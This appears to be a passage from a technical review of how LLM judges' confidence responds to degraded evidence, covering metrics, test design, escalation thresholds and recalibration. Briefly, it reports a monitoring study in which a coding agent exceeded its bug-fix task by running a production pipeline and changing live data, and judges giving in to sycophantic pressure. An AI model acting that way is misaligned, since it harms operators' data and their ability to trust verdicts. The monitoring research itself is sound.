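The ratio of the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy is meaningless when accuracy falls only slightly. With 200 items per condition and an accuracy near 0.90, a measured fall of 0.02 is compatible with anything from a rise of 0.04 to a fall of 0.08, so dividing by it can give almost any result. Researchers should therefore publish both falls and the difference between them alongside the ratio. This difference is the growth in overconfidence, and it stays stable when accuracy barely changes. For Qwen2-VL's stated confidence, it is 0.741. Blind-spot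 width also avoids dividing by a fall in accuracy, but it can be calculated only when severity is measured in physical units.

### Effect sizes, rank correlations and proper scores

Hossain and colleagues used the effect size d_z, which divides the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the falls. It therefore measures how uniform a reaction is, not whether it is large enough. Mild snow lowered GPT-4o's confidence more than mild shadow did, but d_z was higher for shadow. Suppose a judge's accuracy halves, but its confidence falls by only 0.01 on half of the images and 0.03 on the rest. Its d_z is 2, which most researchers would call huge.

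A rank correlation with severity also ignores the size of the drop. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.89 to 0.88 while accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 to 0.50, both correlate perfectly with severity, but the response ratio is 0.07 (0.02/0.30). Adding severity levels makes a perfect correlation less likely to occur by chance, since five confidence values in random order produce one only once in 120 times, but the correlation still ignores size.

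The Brier score does penalize a confidence that is too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes it as a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a judge gets the best expected score only by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is q and the judge states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The second is unavoidable and is largest when q is 0.5. For the judge that keeps stating 0.90, blurring the images raises the score by 0.32, half from the wrong number and half from the harder task. A worse Brier score on degraded inputs therefore does not prove under-reaction, because a perfectly calibrated judge's score would usually get worse too.

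*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) extends this to a judge that states several different values:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated confidence level and the judge's accuracy at that level. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels, so it is 0 for a judge that always states the same confidence. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. Computing reliability separately for each severity of degradation shows how much of the change in the Brier score comes from miscalibration.

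*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies this split to 842 questions answered by small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement over ten calls (0.037 vs. 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 vs. 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 vs. 0.171). After recalibration, the stated confidences clustered near the models' average accuracy of 28%, which kept their ECE low but left them of little use for finding errors.

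### When a judge uses only a few values

Models that state only a few different confidence values also cause problems for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, with the least confident answers rejected first. Accuracy is undefined once every answer has been rejected, so by convention the curve ends at 1.0.

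A judge that always states 0.90 gives an operator no way to reject some verdicts and keep others, so its accuracy-rejection curve has only two points. If the judge is right half the time, accuracy is 0.50 with nothing rejected and 1.0, by convention, with everything rejected. A straight line between these points gives an area of 0.75, as if rejecting more verdicts steadily improved accuracy on the rest. Stepwise interpolation, which holds accuracy at 0.50 until the next real cut-off, gives the correct area of 0.50.

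*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows that this choice can reverse a ranking of methods. The table gives the paper's averages for Qwen3-32B over four text-classification datasets, with ranks in brackets.

| Confidence method | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four calls | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
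| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, after listing two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average stated confidence over four calls | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probabilities | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement over four calls has at most four possible values, so most of its curve consists of straight lines, which inflate the area under it. Token probabilities take so many values that the two calculations give the same area. Random confidences scored 0.652, which should be close to the model's accuracy. If so, a constant confidence would have scored about 0.83 with straight lines, better than all five methods.

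*ShiftGuard* (2026) instead averages over every possible order of the tied items. This also gives 0.50 for the judge that always states 0.90.

Sparse values limit operators as well as researchers. On one set of movie reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but the next cut-off, which took accuracy above 98%, meant rejecting 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer values by weighting each possible digit of the stated number by its token probability:

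confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Confidence can also be calculated by averaging the possible values of each digit, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose a model prints 95, but the first digit had a 0.7 probability of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the second had a 0.8 probability of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The averages are 8.7 and 4, so the confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. On the movie reviews, this method reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. Averaged over the four datasets, it hardly changed the ECE (0.234 compared with 0.235). In a degradation test, it might reveal a small reaction that the printed number does not show, provided the vendor returns token probabilities.

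Stated confidence can be informative even when a judge uses only a few values. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave most items a 5. It agreed with people on 92.8% of those items, but only at chance level on items it gave a 2 or 3.

Ghosh and colleagues excluded stated confidence wherever a model used fewer than three distinct values. That makes sense when comparing how well different signals rank answers, but in a test of under-reaction it would remove the clearest cases, which are judges whose stated confidence never changes.

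### A test for a judge

Experiments on other tasks already contain most of the parts of a good test. Such a test could be run, for example, on a judge that passes or fails summaries of scanned contracts.

The researchers first need the right verdict for every summary, which the power-line study lacked. They could write correct summaries of 200 contracts, then make a second version of each summary with one wrong date or amount. The errors should be subtle enough that the judge misses some even on a clear scan, because AUROC is undefined when there are no wrong verdicts.

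Next, they show the judge each summary, good or bad, with a clear scan and with smudged ones. The summaries stay the same, so only the judge's evidence changes. The smudge has to cover the clause that settles the verdict.

Researchers should degrade the images in small steps until the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. Preset severity levels often stop well before that point. Fauzan and Surya calculated that the five fog levels of ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark, correspond to visibilities of about 110 to 55 meters. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy stayed at 0.97 or 0.98 at all five levels but collapsed when visibility was around 12 meters. Researchers should also degrade images at the model's input size, because shrinking a larger image can remove the degradation. According to *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), the effect of image clarity appeared only when images were degraded at that size.

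Giving the judge a blank page shows how it responds with no evidence, and can also expose a badly designed test. In Fauzan and Surya's pilot, models answered 11 to 16% of four-option questions about a blank image correctly, well below the 25% expected by chance. The wrong options were often more common objects than the right one, so the researchers rebalanced them, and accuracy rose to between 24 and 30%.

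A clear scan of the wrong contract instead tests whether the judge notices that legible evidence is irrelevant. If the judge fails the summary with high confidence, it may only be reporting that this contract doesn't support the summary. The prompt therefore needs to give the judge a way to report a mismatch.

Researchers should ask for confidence in several ways. Ghosh and colleagues tried a number from 0 to 100, five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. The pairwise correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two-thirds, but the models passed 27% of the time when they stated a confidence of 90 or more.

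Each call should be run several times so that random variation isn't mistaken for a reaction. The results should include refusals and missing confidence scores at every severity. Ferdous's multiple-choice format didn't allow refusals, and the compressed version of the small model stated a confidence in only 64% of its replies. A second run that forces a verdict would measure the judge's accuracy on the cases it declined.

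With five severities and five runs, this design produces 10,000 replies about only 200 contracts. Treating the replies as independent would make the uncertainty look far too small. The researchers should instead draw 200 contracts at random with replacement, keep all the replies about each one, and recompute the response ratio. The middle 95% of the ratios from a few thousand draws is the confidence interval. Fauzan and Surya resampled whole images in the same way.

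#### What the results would mean

Suppose three judges each have an accuracy of 0.90 on clear scans and 0.60 on smudged ones, whether the summary is good or bad. The table shows their average confidence. The third judge's confidence depends only on its verdict, so it states 0.90 whenever it passes a summary and 0.10 whenever it fails one.

| Summary, scan | Accuracy | Confidence tracks accuracy | Confidence under-reacts | Confidence copies the score |
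|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, clear | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Bad, clear | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Good, smudged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Bad, smudged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The first two judges have response ratios of 1 and 0.17. The third judge would wrongly pass a test that used only good summaries, because its confidence on those falls from 0.82 to 0.58, a ratio of 0.8. On bad summaries, its confidence rises as the scan gets worse. The clearest sign of copying is its low confidence on bad summaries with clear scans.

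Some prompts may encourage a judge to copy its relevance score as its confidence. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) repeats the judge's own score in the prompt, then asks how confident it is that the score is correct. Researchers could check for copying by giving the verdict in words instead of a number in some of the prompts.

Scores on a longer scale need one more distinction. A judge that gives lower scores in fog may have become harsher, or it may have become worse at telling good work from bad. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit a model from educational testing that can separate the two:

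P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the item, β_k is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give a score of at least k, and α is how sharply its scores separate good items from bad. Choi and colleagues fitted a separate α and β_k for each wording of the prompt but kept each item's θ the same across wordings. Researchers could likewise fit a separate α and β_k for each severity of degradation. Higher values of β_k would mean a harsher judge. A lower α would mean the judge is less able to tell good items from bad, so its confidence should fall.

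### Testing conviction by challenge

Researchers can also test how firmly a judge holds a verdict without asking it for a number. *Jagged Judges*, published by Meta in August 2026, does this with a set of tests called the Wiggle Framework, applied to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply is unsafe or whether a person wrote a text. The researchers chose borderline items.

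They recorded a baseline verdict. They then repeated the call ten times, added random characters to the prompt, and swapped the order of two arguments, none of which gives the judge new information. Next, they challenged the verdict with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to an expert, or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. They continued the challenges for ten turns, and in the hardest test another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. They counted a change if a two-way verdict flipped or a score from 1 to 5 moved by at least two points.

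The tests without new information changed 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. On average across the judges, repeating the false claim about reviewers changed 19 to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task, and the adaptive persuader changed 62 to 91%. Claude 4.6 Opus would have seemed very sure if an operator had measured its confidence by repeated calls, since it changed only 2% of its verdicts in the tests without new information, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

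Where the right verdict was known, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges, and 70% under the adaptive persuader, were from right to wrong or in that direction. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the other speaker. The pressure made the judges less accurate, but these shares don't show that they were more likely to change a verdict when it was right. If a judge is right on 70% of two-way verdicts, 70% of random flips would be from right to wrong.

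Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge best predicted which verdicts would change. Its average correlation with the rate at which verdicts changed was 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for a single judge's agreement with itself over repeated calls.

*Jagged Judges* did not degrade the judges' evidence, but the same challenges could be used in a degradation test, where giving in can be reasonable. A judge that sees only fog has good reason to defer to three reviewers who may have seen a clear photograph, so its verdicts should become easier to overturn as the fog thickens. If they do while its stated confidence stays at 0.95, the fog has affected how firmly the judge holds its verdict but not the confidence it reports.

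## What can an automated overseer do with such a signal?

The common rule is to accept the verdicts a judge is confident about and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. On ordinary inputs, this can match the stronger judge's accuracy at a lower cost. But if the judge stays confident when its evidence gets worse, the extra errors are accepted too, and the operator gets no warning.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

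*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with JEV, a hosted service from TypeSafe. JEV reads a question and some material, and returns a probability for each permitted verdict but no written text. The paper used the largest probability as JEV's confidence, so its results concern a signal closer to token probabilities than to a stated number.

A thousand judgments cost about $12 with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge tested, and 4 cents with JEV. Both were right on 92.5% of the RewardBench pairs. When checking short answers against supplied evidence, JEV was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 88.4%. But on JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. JEV did well when the verdict was evident from the text and poorly when it had to work something out, as on logic puzzles, where it was 28 points behind GPT-6.

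JEV's confidence predicted its errors well, with an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on the evidence task and 0.73 on JudgeBench. When its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time, and GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the same cases. When its confidence was below 0.9, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

Li and colleagues then used JEV's verdicts where its confidence was high and sent the rest of the cases to GPT-6. The table shows accuracy in percent on four sets of answer pairs.

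| Test pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.90 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 0.90 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 65% | 67% |
| PPE correctness (400) | 0.95 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude (170) | 0.99 | 70.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89% | 91% |

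The thresholds were chosen on separate pairs before these pairs were scored, and the PPE and Claude tests were run live. The combination beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges made different mistakes. The rule sent more cases to GPT-6 and saved less money on sets where JEV was weaker, as it should if JEV's confidence is useful.

#### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, Li and colleagues ran both judges on about 100 labelled pairs from the new task. Each pair gets a value d, which is −1 if the combination is wrong where GPT-6 alone is right, +1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. They took the cheapest threshold that met this condition:

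mean(d) − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of pairs. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, so the rule allows a loss of at most two points even if the sample made the change look better than it is. On the PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lowered accuracy by exactly two points. With 100 pairs, the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the threshold was raised to 0.95.

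In simulations, choosing the threshold by measured loss alone lowered accuracy by more than two points in 40 to 50% of trials, compared with about 5% under the pessimistic rule.

#### Confident without evidence

The method failed on a set of 200 longer answers that judges had to check for false claims without any reference text. Half of the answers contained false claims, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have reliably separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did little better. It was right 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96.

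The same two judges agreed with about 70% of the labels on summaries that came with their source documents. The two sets also differ in content and in how people labelled them, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of removing evidence. It is still a reason to doubt that a judge's confidence will fall sharply when the judge has nothing to check against.

JEV's confidence was also less useful when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Its AUROC was 0.76 on those pairs and 0.84 on pairs where both answers were written in the same style.

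JEV is a vendor's product, and its size and training data are secret. Li and colleagues could not explain why it succeeds or fails, or rule out that it had seen the benchmarks in training. They also did not degrade any inputs.

### What the rule does with noisy evidence

The earlier example of an observer who judges an item from one noisy reading shows what could go wrong if an operator accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 and the noise then doubles.

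| Input | Verdicts accepted | Accepted verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48% | 96% |
| Noisy, observer knows of the change | 5% | 93% |
| Noisy, observer assumes a clean input | 63% | 77% |

An observer who knows about the noise escalates nearly everything, and the few verdicts the operator still accepts are nearly as reliable as before. An observer who doesn't know about the noise escalates fewer cases than on clean inputs, so the operator would see the human reviewers' workload fall while accepted wrong verdicts rose eightfold, from 1.8% of all cases to 14.7%.

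Escalating a doubtful case to a second judge may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had JEV and three low-cost language models make the same 5,003 judgments. Each judgment applied one written criterion to one text, such as an essay or a chatbot reply. Where JEV was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Combining JEV with one of these models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

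Li and colleagues had a better result on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. A strong model can work out the answers in JudgeBench, while most of Rao and Callison-Burch's items are labelled with human ratings. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, JEV and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. Some of the shared errors may therefore arise because the raters followed a convention that the written criteria left out.

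Degraded evidence looks more like a case of shared errors. If a smudge hides the date on a contract, a stronger judge that receives the same scan can't recover it by reasoning for longer. The operator would do better to seek clearer evidence, such as the original document, or escalate to a person who can get it. In Vohra and Xu's calculation for large photographs, for example, the same model received detailed tiles whenever it had declined or stated a low confidence.

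### Why a fixed threshold can fail when the judge stays the same

So far the judge itself got worse. A threshold can also become unsafe when only the work it judges gets worse.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are good, the judge passes 720 of those and 20 of the 200 bad ones, so a pass is right 97% of the time. If conditions worsen and only 200 of the 1,000 outputs are good, it passes 180 of those and 80 of the 800 bad ones, so a pass is right only 69% of the time.

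The judge's overall accuracy is 90% in both cases because its fail verdicts became more reliable (from 69% right to 97%) while its pass verdicts became less reliable. If it stated a confidence of 0.90 every time, it would look perfectly calibrated in both cases, so an operator who acts mainly on passes needs to measure calibration separately for passes and fails.

In terms of odds, the correction is simple:

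odds that a passed output is good = (0.90 / 0.10) × odds that any output is good

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by nine. If there are four good outputs for every bad one, the odds after a pass are 36 to 1. If there is one good output for every four bad ones, they are 2.25 to 1. An operator who checks a small random sample of recent outputs can estimate the starting odds and adjust the threshold.

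### Half-hidden traffic signs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with this kind of shift. Four systems built on GPT-4o had to explain what 30 British traffic signs meant. The researchers varied how much of each sign was visible, from 10% to 100%, and collected 4,680 answers.

Only the answering systems saw the covered signs. The judges, which were also GPT-4o, compared each written answer with a written description of the sign, so their evidence was just as good when only 10% of the sign was visible. One judge scored the answer's quality from 0 to 10, and another decided whether the answer meant the same as the description.

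| Visible part of the sign | Answers | Answers scoring above 7 | Share of those that failed the equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 217 | 21.7% |
| 80% | 720 | 319 | 32.0% |
| 70% | 720 | 283 | 27.6% |
| 50% | 720 | 205 | 27.3% |
| 30% | 720 | 54 | 63.0% |
| 20% | 720 | 66 | 54.5% |
| 10% | 720 | 37 | 54.1% |

A score above 7 was much less trustworthy when most of the sign was hidden, because good answers had become so rare that bad ones made up more than half of the high scores. The quality judge itself seems to have become less lenient, since it gave high scores to a far smaller share of the bad answers. At full visibility, at most 190 answers failed the equivalence check, and 47 of them (at least 24%) scored above 7. At 10% visibility, at least 550 answers failed it, and only 20 of them (less than 4%) scored above 7.

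Counting errors as a share of all answers would hide this. High-scoring answers that failed the equivalence check fell from 13.1% of all answers at full visibility to 2.8% at 10% visibility, so an operator who tracked that figure would think the system had become safer.

The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The first author checked 49 answers by hand, accepting 17 that the equivalence judge had rejected and rejecting none that it had accepted. The equivalence judge is stricter than an ordinary reader, so it probably rejected some high-scoring answers that were acceptable. Each of the three lowest visibility levels also had only 37 to 66 high-scoring answers, all about the same 30 signs.

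Noe and colleagues conclude that operators should discount a high score most when the input is degraded. This is good advice for an operator who knows how much of a sign was visible, even though the judge's own input was not degraded. If the judge had also worked from the covered sign, it would probably have accepted more bad answers, making a high score even less reliable.

### The same threshold with a different judge

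A threshold that suits one judge may also be wrong for another. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as monitors of AI coding agents. The researchers inserted failures, such as a leaked password, into 2,904 records of agents' work. Each model read the records and scored the severity from 1 to 10.

Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and Claude models low ones. In one case, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference score was 8, but GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 2. An operator who reviews everything scored 7 or higher would have caught this case with GPT-5.5 and missed it with either Claude model.

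A judge can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated on the severity scale. Apollo Research therefore measured both the rank correlation with the reference scores and the average distance from them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest average distance of any single model. An operator who reviews the 50 worst cases needs only a good ranking, but one who reviews everything above a fixed score needs accurate scores.

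Averaging several calls to the same model barely improved most models' scores, because averaging removes random variation but not a consistent tendency to be harsh or lenient. Averaging scores across models from different companies worked better because their tendencies partly cancelled out. The reference scores came from a group of language models that had access to which failure the researchers had inserted, so the results measure agreement with that group rather than with an independent truth.

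### Can the signal be repaired?

Operators can reword the prompt, read the confidence from inside the model, recalibrate it, replace it with an interval, or check the input before the model judges it. The main studies of the first four methods used ordinary inputs. Researchers tested input checks on blurred, blank and mismatched images, but did not measure whether a judge's later verdicts improved.

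#### Warning the judge about overconfidence

Hsiao's warning about past overconfidence, combined with the request to argue both sides, reduced calibration error much more for some judges than for others. The error fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the full prompt lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the newer ones.

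Hsiao also argues that stated confidence has become a better signal than token probabilities in newer models. The evidence comes from four OpenAI models that scored news summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance. Experts agree well on consistency and much less on relevance. Token-probability scores held up better on the more subjective tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence also agreed more closely with the experts in each successive model, while the token-probability scores' agreement went up and down.

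This is a narrow basis for a general claim. It covers one company's models on three tasks, and it measured agreement with human ratings, not whether the judge's own errors were caught. The two methods also used different questions, one requesting a rating from 1 to 5 and the other a true-or-false verdict with a confidence.

A general warning can help a judge that is always too confident, but it doesn't identify the bad inputs. Suppose a judge's stated confidence is 0.95 on clear photographs and 0.93 in fog. If the warning lowers both numbers by 0.10, the difference between them is still 0.02. Fauzan and Surya directly instructed two models to give low numbers on unclear images, but the instruction had almost no effect.

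#### Reading confidence from inside the judge

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from the numbers inside a model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* trains probes to predict whether a judge's verdict is correct, using the judge's internal state at the last token. The training uses verdicts with known answers and minimizes the Brier score.

For a judge based on Llama 70B, the expected calibration error on questions with checkable answers was 0.131 for stated confidence, 0.208 for agreement over ten calls and 0.025 for the probe. The probe needs only one call, so it uses about a tenth as much computation as the ten-call method.

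The probe did less well on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. On JudgeBench its ECE was 0.077, still better than the 0.145 for stated confidence, but on RewardBench it was 0.067, worse than stated confidence at 0.045. RewardBench is easier, and the probe was too cautious there. The researchers point out that caution can be an advantage where mistakes are serious. On degraded inputs, however, the danger is overconfidence, and a probe trained on clear scans has had no examples of verdicts that are wrong because of a smudge.

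Probes also require access to the model's internal state, so an operator can't use them on a judge available only through a vendor's service.

#### Recalibrating for a new task

An operator who has some labelled cases can learn a formula that converts a judge's confidence into a more accurate one. Platt scaling is a common choice:

log-odds(new confidence) = a × log-odds(old confidence) + b

The operator fits a and b to the labelled cases. Temperature scaling is the simpler version with b fixed at zero.

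In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted such formulas on one task and used them on another, testing 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. In their main comparison, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task made it worse in 9%.

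Better judges could gain less and lose more from Platt scaling fitted on another task. For four stronger models with seven to nine billion parameters, it did harm in 55% of transfers. Each test set had only 24 cases, so these averages are more reliable than any individual result.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels or further assumptions. Suppose a judge gives identical outputs in two kinds of fog, but 25% of its answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any single confidence the operator assigns will be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. More unlabelled foggy photographs don't help, because the two cases look the same.

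Recalibration also can't improve the ranking of verdicts, since a formula that always rises with the original confidence keeps them in the same order. If a judge states 0.90 for every verdict, recalibration can only replace it with another number that is the same for every verdict.

An overseer could treat fog as a new task and fit a separate temperature to a small set of labelled foggy cases. That seems more promising than reusing a correction from clear images, which made things worse in Ferdous's low-light test. But a temperature fitted on a small sample can do harm even on the task it was fitted for. When Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for JEV on each of three benchmarks, the probabilities improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two.

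#### Giving a range of scores

The operator can attach a range to each score instead of a confidence. Conformal prediction does this using a set of cases that people have already rated. In the simplest version, the operator measures how far the judge's score was from the human rating in each case. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the operator takes the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 1.2, a new score of 3.4 gets a range from 2.2 to 4.6, which should contain the human rating at least 90% of the time.

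*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine more elaborate versions, most of which can give wider ranges to harder cases. When GPT-4o mini judged news summaries, the ranges from one standard version contained the human rating in 91 to 94% of cases. Those ranges averaged 1.15 points wide for consistency and 2.87 for coherence, on a scale only 4 points wide. On sets of about 200 reasoning problems, another version's ranges contained the rating only 69 to 79% of the time.

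A range can also be too wide to be useful. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar also applied the method to news summaries and listed every score from 1 to 5 that it could not exclude. On average, about three scores remained for relevance, but about 4.9 remained for consistency and fluency, so the operator learned almost nothing about those two qualities. But Sheng and colleagues found narrow ranges for consistency. The width seems to depend heavily on the judge and the version of the method.

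The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the rated cases and the new ones together would not change their statistics. Exchangeability fails if the rated cases are clear photographs and the new ones are foggy. A distance of 1.2 may have covered 90% of the judge's errors in clear weather and cover only 60% in fog, but the simple method would still give a range of the same width. The versions that adjust to each case use the judge's token probabilities, so they would widen the range properly only if those probabilities change enough in fog.

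#### Checking the input before judging

If a judge's confidence doesn't reflect the quality of its evidence, the operator can measure that quality separately. Tran Thanh (2026), in *Edges Before Embeddings*, built a small image classifier that labels a photograph as sharp, blurred or uncertain. It takes 7 to 35 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the settings. Excluding the images it marked as uncertain, it caught 96.3% of the blurred images in a standard set of motion-blurred video frames, and 99.8% of the images it called blurred were blurred.

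The test covered one dataset and one type of blur. The classifier made no errors on the images set aside for choosing a cut-off, so those images were no help in choosing one. Tran Thanh advises using a sample of real traffic instead.

The operator could also ask a language model to check the image. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) describes a working system in which GPT-4o checks farmers' photographs for ten problems, such as blur, bad lighting and obstruction. GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer for the same photograph, and the developers propose replacing it with a small model.

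Models may have better information about image quality than their answers suggest. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) used linear probes to predict people's ratings of image quality from the internal states of two small vision-language models. The predictions had a rank correlation with the ratings of about 0.9 when the probes were applied to the part that processes the image, and 0.84 to 0.89 when they were applied to the last layer. Most of the information is therefore still present just before the model produces an answer. An operator with access to the model's internals could run a probe for image quality in the same call as the judgement.

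An image can be sharp and still be the wrong one for the question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one, a different image of the same kind, or an unrelated one. Before training, the models treated 45 to 88% of the blank or wrong images as if they were the right ones. After training, they treated 3 to 18% that way, mostly when the wrong image was of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also made them decline some valid images. One model declined 3.5 to 25% of these, depending on the training run.

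General image quality is only a rough guide to whether the judge can reach a verdict, because a contract may be sharp everywhere except at the termination date. For a judge that checks dates, a more useful test is whether a text-recognition program can read the relevant clause. Operators could also use the quality measurement to set a separate threshold for each level of degradation instead of rejecting bad inputs. They would need labelled cases at every level, which the test design for under-reaction would supply.
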